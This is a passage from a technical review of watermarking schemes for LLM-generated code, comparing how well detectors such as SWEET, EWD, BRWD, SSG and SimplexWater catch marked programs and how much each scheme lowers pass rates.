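The watermark made no measurable difference on Gemma. On Llama, it led to about one fewer working program in every 32. The paper summarises this as a loss of at most three points, which is a little generous because the interval for Llama extends past the five-point limit, so a larger loss remains possible.

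Between 25% and 31% of the marked programs were identical, character for character, to the unmarked program from the same seed. Identical programs pass or fail together, so the loss on Llama comes entirely from the other 70% or so, where it is a little over four points.

Any detector also gives identical programs identical scores, which partly explains the weak detection. If the scores of marked and unmarked programs follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked programs catches about 2% of marked ones. On prose, at the same false-positive rate, the detector caught 39% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. Longer samples could not improve detection on code in the same way, because fewer than 1% of Gemma programs reached 200 tokens.

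The detector simply averaged the g-values. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SynthID-Text, describes a better detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. It might raise the figures for code, but it cannot tell a marked program from an identical unmarked one.

### What the 2023 benchmarks found

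Earlier tests found much larger losses. In *MARKMYWORDS*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) tuned several watermarks until they preserved the quality of prose, then applied the same settings to 300 programming problems from the APPS collection. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed 17.5% of the tests without a watermark, 11% with a green list and 11.5% with Gumbel-max sampling, which the paper calls the exponential scheme. Each watermark therefore eliminated more than a third of the successes. Detection was better than in the 2026 test, with the detector identifying 40% of the green-list programs and 58% of the Gumbel-max ones at a false-positive rate of 2%.

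*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported still larger drops, but its code test is weak evidence about whether watermarked programs work. Models had to write the next line of a Python, C# or Java file, and the reference answers averaged about nine tokens. The score measured how closely the line resembled the original, without running it. In one example the original line was `device = Device(token=deviceToken)` and the model without a watermark wrote `dev = Device(deviceToken)`. Both create the same object, yet the second loses points for its wording. A watermark that only changed variable names would also lower the score.

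The watermarks in that test were also extremely strong. Tu and colleagues adjusted each one until the detector caught about 95% of marked texts across all their tasks, many of which had very short answers. For Llama2-7B-chat, the green-list schemes needed a bias of 10 to 15. A bias of 10 multiplies the weight of a green token by about 22,000, which in practice bans most red tokens. The model's code score fell from 50.0 to between 17.0 and 27.8, depending on the scheme. One marked answer to the example above began `dev = Device(dev token__')`, which does not parse. Piet and colleagues objected that nobody can make a mark detectable in fewer than ten tokens without seriously harming quality.

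In an appendix to *WaterBench*, two variants of a distortion-free scheme lowered the average score from 37.5 to 33.0 and 35.6 on a category that combines code completion with question answering. At a strict threshold, the detector flagged only 8.8% and 22.5% of those outputs.

Vendors now deploy a distortion-free scheme, which leaves the distribution of a single response unchanged, whereas the heaviest losses in 2023 came from strong biases. Green lists also lowered pass@1 in tests by Lee and colleagues. Nemecek and colleagues later ran the programs and measured the effect of a new seed, neither of which *WaterBench* did. But Gumbel-max sampling is also distortion-free, and it lost six points on APPS.

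### Why a distortion-free mark can still cost points

Dathathri and colleagues distinguish three levels of "distortion-free" watermarking, and *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) makes nearly the same distinctions. The weakest level covers a single token. Averaged over all random seeds, the watermark picks each token as often as the model would. A stronger level covers one whole response, and the strongest covers many responses together. A benchmark consists of thousands of responses, so only the strongest level would guarantee an unchanged score in any particular run.

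The average is taken over keys, but a service or an experiment normally uses one fixed key. Suppose a model is choosing between a right token with a probability of 60% and a wrong one with 40%. Each layer of the SynthID-Text tournament compares two candidates drawn from these probabilities. If both tokens have the same g-value, the probabilities don't change. If only the right token has a g-value of 1, it wins unless both candidates are wrong, so its probability rises to 84%. If only the wrong token has a 1, the right token wins only when both candidates are right, so its probability falls to 36%. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is still 60%. With one key, though, the model gets the same case every time it reaches that choice, and later layers push the probabilities further towards 0 or 100%.

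One effect of this in a benchmark is that the ten programs for each problem share the same push, so they vary less than ten independent trials would. Gemma's results fit this. The interval for the effect of the mark is 3.5 points wide, compared with 1.4 points for a new seed, as one would expect if the key raised or lowered scores on individual problems without changing the average.

The second problem is that different programs share short stretches of code. SynthID-Text computes its g-values from the key and the last four tokens. Many programs contain `for i in range(`, and a key that happens to make `1` more likely as the next token does so in all of them, including those where the loop should start at 0. Prompts to chat models also tend to end with the same formatting tokens, so the first token of every reply may be biased in the same way. These biases cancel out over many keys, but not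 necessarily with a single key.

Llama's three-point difference could therefore come from bad luck with one key, or from a flaw in the implementation that would persist under any key. Running the same problems with many keys would help show which. Nemecek and colleagues varied the sampling seed but don't report varying the key.

Repetition within a response breaks even the single-response guarantee. If the same few tokens appear twice, the watermark favors the same next tokens both times. Dathathri and colleagues warn that this can send a model into loops, so they keep a list of the contexts already used in the response and sample without the watermark whenever one recurs. This protects the program but leaves repeated code unmarked. Extending the list to earlier responses strengthens the guarantee but weakens the watermark.

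The Gumbel-max setting that lost six points on APPS took its random numbers from the last three tokens. For schemes that must not change the output, Piet and colleagues recommend longer contexts or a fixed list of random numbers. Only schemes with a fixed list of at least about 16 numbers matched the unmarked model's test pass rate to within 2.2 points. The most efficient of these left a detectable watermark in 28% of programs at temperature 1 and failed entirely at lower temperatures.

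### Little harm or little signal?

The evidence on average quality favours Anthropic, though users who object to marked code can point to Llama's loss. By design, the scheme should cause no average loss over keys. Tests on Gemma found none, and the loss on Llama was far smaller than those found in 2023. According to Dathathri and colleagues, larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token. If so, the mark should change even fewer tokens in code from a leading model than in code from Gemma or Llama.

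That remains a prediction. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it does not mention testing whether watermarked programs run. The problems in the 2026 test were also short, self-contained functions. No published test of SynthID-Text covers a coding agent editing a large project, which takes thousands of choices in sequence.

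A watermark can break code even when it is hard to detect, because a detector needs many small pieces of evidence while a program can fail from one wrong token. For example, a watermark that changes a single operator could make a working program fail and still be almost undetectable.

Some watermarks can be detected in code much more reliably. *RMCW* (2026), which proposes a watermark built on error-correcting codes, tested several schemes on MBPP with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gumbel-max sampling reached an AUROC of 0.907 and a green list reached 0.858, far above the 0.57 that Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text on the same model. All the watermarked versions solved fewer problems than the unwatermarked model. Gumbel-max solved 36.6%, the green list 35.7% and the paper's own scheme 34.5%.

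The difference between the schemes probably doesn't explain a gap that large, since Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text at least as detectable as Gumbel-max on prose. The gap may instead come from a setup that produced more varied answers in one test, which would raise detection and lower the pass rate. Llama solved about 36% of the problems in one test and 61% in the other, though the problem sets differ. Lee and colleagues saw both effects with StarCoder when they raised the temperature. High detection on code may therefore come from conditions that few programmers would choose.

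Nemecek and colleagues conclude that marking code burdens the provider, who must make its output detectable, but hardly burdens the user. They assume that code falls under the same legal duty as other text, overlooking the European Commission's exemption for source code. The mark would still be of little help in tracing a short program back to a model.

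## Does it help to mark only the uncertain tokens?

Biasing forced tokens can break a program, and counting them during detection dilutes the evidence of a watermark. Several schemes therefore treat tokens differently depending on their entropy, and in most tests they detect far more marked code than the ordinary green list does. But their detectors need a measure of the model's uncertainty at each step, and someone who has only the finished code must estimate it.

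### A threshold at both ends

Lee and colleagues named their scheme SWEET, for Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding. At each step the software computes the entropy of the next-token distribution. If the entropy is above a set threshold, it builds a green list and adds the bias as usual. Otherwise it samples without the bias. The detector runs the model over the code, recomputes every entropy and applies the usual z-score formula only to tokens whose entropy is above the threshold.

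Raising the threshold leaves more tokens unmarked, so pass@1 rises back towards its level without a watermark. Detection first improves and then gets worse. To see why, suppose that half the vocabulary is green and a program has 200 tokens. Of these, 120 are forced, 60 are fairly free and come out green 60% of the time, and 20 are very free and come out green 75% of the time.

| Tokens counted | Surplus of green tokens | Standard deviation | Average z-score |
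|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 11 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| The 80 free ones | 11 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the 20 freest | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Raising the threshold at first discards only noise, but eventually discards evidence too. Lee and colleagues prove that the threshold raises the guaranteed minimum z-score as long as it doesn't discard too many tokens. If the remaining tokens have twice the average surplus, for example, the detector can discard up to three quarters of the text without lowering that minimum.

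To choose an entropy threshold without trial and error, they ran the code model StarCoder once over a large collection of Python code and estimated which threshold would give the highest z-score. The estimate was 0.82 to 0.87, and the best values on their benchmarks lay between about 0.3 and 0.9. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a choice among three has 1.10, so a threshold of 0.85 excludes every choice between two tokens.

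The main tests used StarCoder at a temperature of 0.2 on HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems. For each scheme, the table gives the setting with the best detection among those that lowered the pass rate by no more than about a tenth of its unmarked value. The true-positive rates are for detection thresholds that flag at most 5% of human-written solutions.

| Benchmark | Scheme | pass@1 | AUROC | True-positive rate |
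|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (unmarked 33.4%) | Green list | 29.6% | 0.822 | 40.2% |
| | SWEET | 32.6% | 0.943 | 83.5% |
| MBPP (unmarked 37.8%) | Green list | 34.5% | 0.718 | 17.8% |
| | SWEET | 33.8% | 0.873 | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 (unmarked 26.3%) | Green list | 23.9% | 0.627 | 15.2% |
| | SWEET | 23.7% | 0.815 | 38.4% |

SWEET detected two to three times as many marked programs as the green list did, for a similar loss of working programs. When Lee and colleagues required a detection AUROC of at least 0.9, the green list's pass@1 on DS-1000 fell to 8.6%. SWEET's fell to 18.8%, which was still more than a quarter below the score without a watermark.

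They chose these settings on the benchmarks themselves, with four thresholds to choose from for SWEET at every green-list setting, which favors SWEET somewhat. But SWEET also did better at each fixed threshold on all three benchmarks. The Java results were less clear, because SWEET had the higher AUROC but caught 45.7% of marked programs against the green list's 51.8%.

The threshold doesn't carry over from one model to another. For a test on whole Python classes, Lee and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of StarCoder, whose token predictions were much more certain. They had to search thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and bias strengths up to 20. Detection was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.98, but a threshold of 0.01 leaves only almost perfectly certain tokens unmarked.

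### Weighting tokens instead of skipping them

SWEET gives the same weight to a token just above the threshold and to one far above it. Lu and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a sliding scale, which they call EWD, for Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection. EWD leaves generation alone. The model writes with an ordinary green list, which biases every token, and only the detector changes. Each token gets the weight

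W = S − C

where S is its spike entropy and C is the lowest value that spike entropy can take, which belongs to a certain token. The detector adds up the weights of the green tokens and compares the total with what chance would give:

z = (sum of green weights − γ × sum of all weights) / √(γ(1 − γ) × sum of squared weights)

With a bias strength of 2 and half the vocabulary green, a 50/50 choice gets a weight of 0.157, about 23 times the weight of a 99/1 choice (0.0067). A token with probability 1 gets a weight of zero.

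This weight is proportional to the minimum green surplus that the theorem of Kirchenbauer and colleagues guarantees for the token. The choice makes sense because weighting every token in proportion to its expected surplus gives the highest average z-score of any weighting. In the 200-token example, such weights would raise the average from 2.5 to 2.7.

Lu and colleagues ran three detectors on the same marked programs from StarCoder, generated at a temperature of 0.7. At a false-positive rate of 5%, counting every token caught 41% of marked programs on HumanEval, SWEET's detector caught 67% and EWD caught 69%. On MBPP the figures were 35%, 65% and 74%. Most of the gain therefore comes from ignoring forced tokens, and the finer weighting adds a little more. Other rising weight functions also beat SWEET's detector in their tests, so the exact curve matters little. On news text, all three detectors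 caught nearly all marked passages.

EWD needs no threshold, and an operator can apply it to text already watermarked with a green list. But it changes only detection, so the bias still acts on every forced token and the code breaks as often as it would with any other detector.

### Scoring each token by surprise

Entropy measures how much choice the model had, but it doesn't show which token the model preferred or whether that token was green. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* that this wastes evidence. Their detector, BRWD, compares each token's probability with and without the watermark.

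The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With P again standing for the total probability on green tokens and d for the bias strength, it comes to:

- green token: d − ln(1 + (e^d − 1)P)
- red token: −ln(1 + (e^d − 1)P)

BRWD adds up these scores and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. With a bias strength of 2, the scores are as follows.

| Probability on green tokens | Score if the token is green | Score if it is red |
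|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.94 | −0.06 |
| 50% | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −1.99 |

In the Python line, if the 99% bracket is red and its alternative is green, the bias raises the alternative's chance from 1% to 6.9%, so seeing the alternative is strong evidence of the watermark. EWD would barely count it because the entropy is low. A red token where nearly all the probability was green is strong evidence that there is no watermark, and EWD barely counts that token either.

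The green tokens that give the strongest evidence of a watermark are thus those where the bias overrode a choice the model was almost sure of, and these are also the tokens most likely to break a program. BRWD does not depend on them, though. Huang and colleagues found that it worked about as well on text marked with SWEET, which never biases low-entropy tokens.

The tests used the code model StarCoder2-7B at a temperature of 0.2. With an ordinary green list and a 5% false-positive rate, BRWD detected 83% of marked programs on HumanEval and 91% on MBPP. EWD detected 61% and 66%, and the plain count detected 29% and 24%. At a 1% false-positive rate, BRWD's figures fell to 64% and 44%, compared with 45% and 35% for EWD. The paper reports no pass rates. BRWD is only a detector, so any damage to the code comes from the marking scheme.

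Huang and colleagues prove that BRWD is optimal, meaning that no detector with the same false-positive rate catches more marked text. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that the best test between two fully known distributions uses their likelihood ratio. Here, the two distributions are the model's output with and without the watermark, given the same known prompt. But a false accusation concerns a human author, and nobody knows the probabilities with which people write code. According to *TANGO* (2026), which derives its own detector in a similar way, computing the exact ratio would require summing over every possible prompt, running the model for both terms and knowing the human distribution.

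Huang and colleagues measured how much worse BRWD detects the watermark when it substitutes the plain model's probabilities for the human author's. They simulated a human author by adding random noise to the raw scores of Llama-2-7B, so they knew the author's true probabilities. At one noise level, the resulting code was about as predictable to the model as real human code. At that level, BRWD's average scores for marked and unmarked text were 16 points apart with the plain model's probabilities and 89 points apart with the true ones. BRWD still separated the two groups with the substitute, but far from optimally.

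Real human code also contains more tokens that are unlikely under the model. These tokens are as likely to be red as green, so they don't change the average score much, but they spread the scores more widely, and the operator needs a higher threshold. No simple formula gives that threshold. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes the same drawback in a likelihood-ratio detector for Gumbel-max sampling. It also reports that the detector gave very strong evidence on untouched text, but after any edit did no better than the usual test and sometimes worse, because the model's probabilities depend on the whole context.

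BRWD held up somewhat better than EWD when Huang and colleagues renamed half the variables in marked MBPP programs. Its true-positive rate at 5% false positives fell to 47%, compared with 30% for EWD. When they renamed all the variables, the rates were 24% for BRWD and 18% for EWD.

### What other groups found

*CATMark* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the ordinary green list, SWEET and EWD on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a newer and much stronger code model, which had to solve each problem and comment every line. The paper's own scheme replaces SWEET's fixed entropy threshold with one that moves. It groups generation steps by how similar their next-token distributions are, records past entropies for each group, and marks a token only if its entropy falls in the upper part of its group's record. It marks about the top 39% of tokens in a group whose average entropy is 0.5, and about the top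 86% if the average is 2. The HumanEval results were as follows.

| Scheme | pass@1 | AUROC | True-positive rate (false positives under 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, all tokens counted | 74.4% | 0.734 | 21.3% |
| Green list, EWD detector | 74.6% | 0.964 | 81.7% |
| SWEET, threshold 0.6 | 81.1% | 0.945 | 67.7% |
| SWEET, threshold 1.2 | 82.3% | 0.893 | 43.9% |
| CATMark | 82.3% | 0.970 | 82.9% |

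These results confirm both halves of the idea. Leaving low-entropy tokens unmarked kept pass@1 about seven or eight points higher, and weighting tokens by entropy made the same green-list text far easier to detect. A badly chosen threshold can weaken detection, though. Moving SWEET's from 0.6 to 1.2 raised pass@1 by 1.2 points but lowered detection by 24 points. On MBPP the detection results followed a similar pattern, but every pass rate lay between 50.5% and 51.6%, so selective marking had hardly any damage to prevent. Zhang and colleagues give no pass rate for unmarked code. Comments also helped every detector because they are the freest text in a program, but anyone can delete them without changing what the code does.

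SWEET did less well in a smaller test. *MorphMark* (2025), which proposes a green list with an adjustable bias, tested StarCoder2-3B on HumanEval. Its pass rates correspond to 41 of 164 problems solved without a watermark, 31 with SWEET, and 34 with EWD, which scores text from a green-list watermark that biases every token. SWEET should do less harm than that watermark, so the three-problem difference is probably noise. The ten-problem loss against unmarked code is less likely to be noise. MorphMark's own watermark, paired with EWD's detector, solved 39.

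Protecting the certain tokens may not be enough, because an uncertain token isn't always safe to change, as Kim and colleagues warned about keywords. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) raises the same objection for factual text. It measured the entropy of tokens that state facts, such as dates, numbers and identifiers, and found that they are not all below SWEET's threshold of 0.695. The watermark can therefore bias the choice of a date even if only one date fits the source document.

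### The detector has to reconstruct the model's uncertainty

To detect a watermark, SWEET, EWD and BRWD all run a language model over the text. Its probabilities match those at generation only if the model and its full input, including the prompt, are the same. The prompt matters because it makes some tokens more predictable. If a user asks for the number of even values in a list, the `2` in `n % 2` is nearly certain. Without the request, a 3 or a 5 might also be likely, so the `2` looks uncertain. The detector then counts tokens that carry no evidence of a watermark, and with SWEET it may count some that the generator never marked.

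The usual workaround is to put a general instruction in front of the code in place of the real prompt, such as an empty Python function with the note "Generate a solution". Lee and colleagues tried five of these with SWEET and averaged the z-scores. Detection was worse than with the real prompt but better than the plain green list's at every threshold they tested. The other two groups tested single general prompts. The table gives true-positive rates at a 5% false-positive rate on text that an ordinary green list had marked. The no-prompt rates from Lu and colleagues are converted from their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses in one number.

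| Test | Detector | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Lu and colleagues | SWEET | 65% | about 43% |
| | EWD | 74% | about 45% |
| MBPP, Huang and colleagues | EWD | 66% | 37% |
| | BRWD | 91% | 67% |
| HumanEval, Huang and colleagues | EWD | 61% | 42% |
| | BRWD | 83% | 45% |

The plain count, which doesn't use the prompt, caught 35% in the first test, 24% in the second and 29% in the third, so EWD loses most of its lead over it when the prompt is missing. BRWD keeps a large lead on MBPP, but its lead on HumanEval is little more than EWD's. This is a problem for a company that finds suspicious code in a public repository, because it usually doesn't have the prompt, but not for a teacher who set the exercise, as Huang and colleagues point out. They also observed that the missing prompt matters less in longer texts, presumably because more of the code shows what the task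 was.

Results on prose also give reason for caution. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite passages of Dickens with a watermark. The detector, which could not see the original passages, then skipped tokens below an entropy threshold, with thresholds up to 2.0 tested. In many settings, no threshold improved detection by even 5% on half the passages, and where one did, the median gain never exceeded 20%. They concluded that the filter is rarely worth its added complexity. Code should benefit more because it has more forced tokens to skip, but its detector must also work without seeing the model's input.

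The detector also needs the model, which the provider of a commercial model won't share with outsiders. A smaller model can stand in for it. Lee and colleagues watermarked code from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and detection worked nearly as well with the 7-billion-parameter version. They suggest this is because both versions were trained on the same data.

*Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detection worsens when a smaller model replaces the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder. On HumanEval, EWD's true-positive rate was 78.0% with the full model, 77.8% with a 3-billion-parameter version and 74.5% with a 1-billion one. On MBPP it fell further, from 67.8% to 60.2% and 56.7%. SWEET's rate on HumanEval fell from 78.9% to 61.5% with the smallest model, but part of that drop arose because the tests with smaller models ran SWEET's detector on code marked with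 an ordinary green list instead of SWEET. None of these tests combined a smaller model with a missing prompt, which is the situation most outsiders would face.

The extra computing time is modest for a single text. Lu and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds to check a 200-token text with EWD and 0.04 seconds with the plain count. Huang and colleagues, using a different graphics processor, measured 0.43 and 0.11 seconds. But a service that checks millions of files would have to keep a large model running just to process them.

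### Predicting entropy with a small tagger

Invisible Entropy attempts to do without the original model. A small language model, SimCSE, turns the text so far into a list of numbers. From these, a simple neural network called the tagger predicts whether the next token's entropy will be below the threshold. Gu and colleagues chose this yes-or-no prediction because predicting the exact value proved too hard. They trained the tagger on MBPP problems, using StarCoder's true entropies as the answers. The tagger was right 81% to 87% of the time on new MBPP problems, depending on the threshold, and 67% to 76% of the time on HumanEval.

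Generation and detection can both use the tagger, so they select the same tokens even where it gets the entropy wrong. That may explain why a rather inaccurate tagger is good enough. In a separate comparison, using the tagger at both stages worked better than using it only at detection.

A second component, the threshold navigator, chooses the threshold for each program. It starts at 1.5 and moves down in steps of 0.3, comparing the number of green tokens and the share of marked tokens with those at the previous threshold. It stops when a lower threshold marks more tokens but yields fewer green ones, and then goes back one step. If the text stayed the same, lowering the threshold could hardly reduce the green count, because every token kept at the higher threshold would still be kept. The rule therefore makes sense only if the model rewrites the program for each threshold, as it does in the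 paper's worked example. There the search settled on 0.6, and the program written at that threshold was both correct and detectable. The model had put a comment before most steps, which gave the watermark more free tokens, so the gain came partly from a different program.

In the results below, SWEET and EWD use the full 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder for detection, and true-positive rates are again measured with false positives below 5%.

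| Scheme | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval true-positive rate | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 33.4% | – | 37.8% | – |
| Green list | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| SWEET | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| EWD | 29.5% | 78.0% | 29.3% | 67.8% |
| Invisible Entropy | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

On HumanEval, Invisible Entropy nearly matches the two schemes that need the full model, with an AUROC of 0.941 against 0.944 for SWEET and 0.943 for EWD. On MBPP, it does about as well as SWEET at detection and clearly worse than EWD, even though its tagger was trained on MBPP, and it also lost a fifth of the working programs. The settings differ between schemes. For example, the green list ran with a stronger bias than EWD, which explains at least some of the green list's high detection rate and low pass rate on MBPP.

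This method reduces the size of the model needed for detection much more than it reduces detection time. The extractor and tagger together have about 130 million parameters, less than 1% of StarCoder's, and a provider could give them to outside checkers without revealing its main model. But checking the HumanEval programs took 100 seconds, compared with 111 for SWEET, 119 for EWD and 56 for the plain count. The difference from SWEET is within the variation between runs. The time saving is probably small partly because the small model processes the text afresh for every token, whereas StarCoder can score a whole program in one pass. Gu and colleagues timed only detection, so these figures exclude the time needed to write several versions of each program for the navigator. They also don't report a test without the prompt.

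## Can more signal be drawn from the same entropy?

SWEET, EWD and Invisible Entropy choose which tokens to mark or count. Even at the tokens they keep, an ordinary green list wastes much of the available entropy. With the 50/50 pair, half of the colourings put both tokens on the same side, so the bias has no effect. Several newer schemes try to waste less, but none can get evidence from a token with only one possible value, because the key cannot change which token is chosen.

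### Splitting the likely tokens evenly

If the software adds 2 to the scores of both `total` and `count`, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. A random split gives m likely tokens the same colour with probability 2^(1−m), which is 50% for two tokens, 25% for three and 12.5% for four. This problem is worst in code, because the model often has only two or three likely tokens to choose from.

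*SSG* (Sort-then-Split by Groups; Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) colours the tokens in pairs instead. At each step the software sorts the tokens by score and pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. A coin toss determined by the key, the preceding token and the two tokens in the pair makes one of them green and the other red. Suppose the likely tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The green side gets either the 40 or the 30, plus either the 20 or the 10, so it holds between 40% and 60% of the probability. A random split can give it anywhere from 0% to 100%. In general, if the top token has probability p, the green side under SSG holds between (1 − p)/2 and (1 + p)/2.

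For the 50/50 pair, this raises the average green share at a bias strength of 2 from 69.0% to 88.1%. The surplus doubles, so reaching an average z-score of 4 takes about 28 tokens instead of 110. The surplus also doubles for the 99/1 pair, but it was tiny before, so reaching the same score still takes about 3,450 tokens.

The harm per token doubles too. The 1% token now comes up 3.5% of the time, instead of 2.3% under an ordinary green list, and the program with 50 fragile positions comes out intact about 16% of the time instead of 32%. Gu, Du and Grundy argue that SSG preserves quality because it adds the same average bias to the scores as a random split does. But a bias that raises both likely tokens does no harm, and SSG replaces those cases with ones where the bias changes the odds between them. An operator could instead use the gain to improve quality. With a bias strength of 0.8, SSG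 gives the same surplus on an even choice as an ordinary green list does with 2, and the 1% token rises only to 1.3%.

Their tests used a bias of 2 throughout and added SSG to the green-list, SWEET and EWD watermarks. The datasets were HumanEval, MBPP and a tenth of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that models solve step by step. The table gives true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

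| Test and model | Green list | with SSG | SWEET | with SSG | EWD | with SSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.0% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 50.0% | 32.9% | 50.6% |
| HumanEval, Llama-3-8B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 7.9% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 59.1% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 37.8% | 58.7% | 53.7% | 62.2% | 57.4% | 74.3% |
| MBPP, Llama-3-8B | 21.1% | 85.5% | 74.1% | 93.0% | 87.7% | 97.1% |
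| GSM8K, DeepSeekMath-7B | 41.7% | 90.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 63.6% | 89.4% | 79.5% | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |

SSG never lowered detection and usually raised it a good deal, although on HumanEval even the best combination missed about two fifths of the marked programs. (The 62.2% for SWEET with SSG on MBPP is probably a misprint, since the F1 score beside it implies about 72%.)

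At the same thresholds, the detector also flagged 13.6% of the MBPP programs and 8.5% of the HumanEval programs that Llama wrote without a watermark. The thresholds presumably came from human-written solutions, which Llama's own code doesn't resemble closely enough. SWEET's 7.9% on HumanEval is below the rate for unwatermarked code, so it is not evidence of a watermark signal.

Adding SSG had no consistent effect on correctness. Across the 18 comparisons, the share of problems solved fell in eight, rose in seven and stayed the same in three, and the average change was close to zero. The extra harm expected from the arithmetic didn't appear, but this test could easily have missed it. EWD scores text generated with an ordinary green list, so EWD and the ordinary green-list method should solve equally many problems. With Llama on HumanEval, they solved 34.1% and 27.4%, so chance alone can evidently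 move a score by almost seven points. Nearly every watermarked version solved fewer problems than the unwatermarked model. Qwen solved 31.8% of HumanEval without a watermark and between 25.6% and 29.9% with one.

Unlike the plain green list, SSG needs the model and the prompt even for a simple count, because the detector must rebuild the pairs by sorting the tokens as the generator did. When Gu, Du and Grundy replaced the real prompt with a general instruction, SSG still raised the green list's true-positive rate from 22% to 61% on MBPP with Llama, but it lowered EWD's from 43% to 28% on HumanEval with Qwen.

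### Pairing tokens with key values

SSG still changes the model's probabilities. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) looked for the strongest evidence a scheme can gather without changing them. They describe a watermark by a table of scores, with one row for each token and one column for each possible value of the key at that step. Given the key value, the sampler favors tokens with high scores in that column, but every token must keep its original probability when averaged over all key values. A joint distribution of tokens and key values that meets this constraint is called a coupling. Finding the best one is an optimal transport problem, like planning how to ship goods from warehouses to shops. Here the tokens' probabilities are the stock, the key values are shops that must each receive an equal share, and the best plan is the one with the highest total score.

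SimplexWater uses scores of 0 and 1. For most pairs of tokens, about a quarter of the key values give a 1 to both tokens, a quarter only to the first, a quarter only to the second, and a quarter to neither. The best coupling for a 70/30 choice is then as follows.

| Key value gives a 1 to | Share of key values | Chance of the 70% token | Chance of the 30% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | 25% | 90% | 10% |
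| Only the 70% token | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Only the 30% token | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Neither token | 25% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | | 70% | 30% |

The bottom row shows why the scheme is distortion-free. The chosen token scores 1 in the first three rows, so marked text averages 0.75 and unmarked text 0.5. For the same choice, a green list with a bias of 2 reaches only 67.6% and raises the 30% token's probability to 35%. Tsur and colleagues also offer an optional "tilt" that makes high-scoring tokens even more likely but distorts the distribution.

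A 99/1 pair allows a much weaker signal. To maximise the score, the sampler should pick the unlikely token whenever the key value favours only that token. That would mean picking it 25% of the time, but its probability is only 1%, so the average score is 0.51.

Tsur and colleagues call SimplexWater optimal among watermarks with binary scores, in a specific sense. They pick a score table, let an opponent choose the worst next-token distribution whose top probability is at most λ (for λ of at least one half), and then use the best coupling. The quantity to maximise is the resulting gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked text. The worst distribution always has two tokens, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. This is a realistic case, because in about 90% of the next-token distributions they measured, the top token had a probability of at least one half. Two tokens are easy to tell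 apart if their rows of 0s and 1s differ in many places, so the search for a good table resembles the search for a good error-correcting code. A classic limit from coding theory then gives a maximum gap, for a vocabulary of m tokens, of:

m(1 − λ) / (2(m − 1))

For a large vocabulary, this is about half the probability of the less likely token. SimplexWater reaches this value by taking its table from the simplex code, in which any two rows differ in just over half of their positions.

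The proof that no binary table can do better has a flaw, though. It assumes a worst case in which the likelier token scores higher for every key value that gives the two tokens different scores. This happens in SimplexWater because one token scores 0 for every key value, but other tables avoid it. For example, a table with three tokens and three key values could have scores of 1, 0, 1 for the first token, 0, 1, 1 for the second and 1, 1, 0 for the third. If the model gives 90% to any one of them and 10% to another, the best coupling raises the average score by 0.1, more than the 0.075 that the formula allows. A better binary table than SimplexWater's may therefore exist, although the experiments don't depend on the theorem.

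### Rare tokens with large scores

A score of 0 or 1 can't show how surprising a choice was. HeavyWater, the second scheme, fills the table with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are fairly common. Tsur and colleagues use the lognormal distribution and 1,024 key values. For the 99/1 pair, the coupling reserves the unlikely token for the ten or so key values where its score exceeds the other token's by the most. Whenever that token appears, it brings a very large score. With many key values, the gap approaches

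∫ Q(u) du, taken from 1 − λ to 1

where Q(u) is the value that a share u of the differences between two random scores falls below. The integral covers the upper end of these differences, so a heavier tail makes it larger.

Gumbel-max sampling is the special case in which the scores come from the Gumbel distribution. For a choice between two tokens, the integral then equals the entropy in nats, which is 0.056 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. A distribution with a heavier tail than Gumbel's gives more signal from the same choice, once the scores are rescaled to the same spread. If one token has a probability of 100%, the integral is zero for any score distribution.

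The tests on code used the LCC completion benchmark and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With Llama-2-7B, replacing a green list of bias 2 with either scheme improved −log₁₀ p by up to 250%. The p-value is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. A 250% gain would turn a p-value of 1 in 100 (2 on this scale) into 1 in 10 million (7 on this scale). HeavyWater also gave stronger detection than the other distortion-free schemes in the comparison, including Gumbel-max sampling and SynthID-Text with 15 layers.

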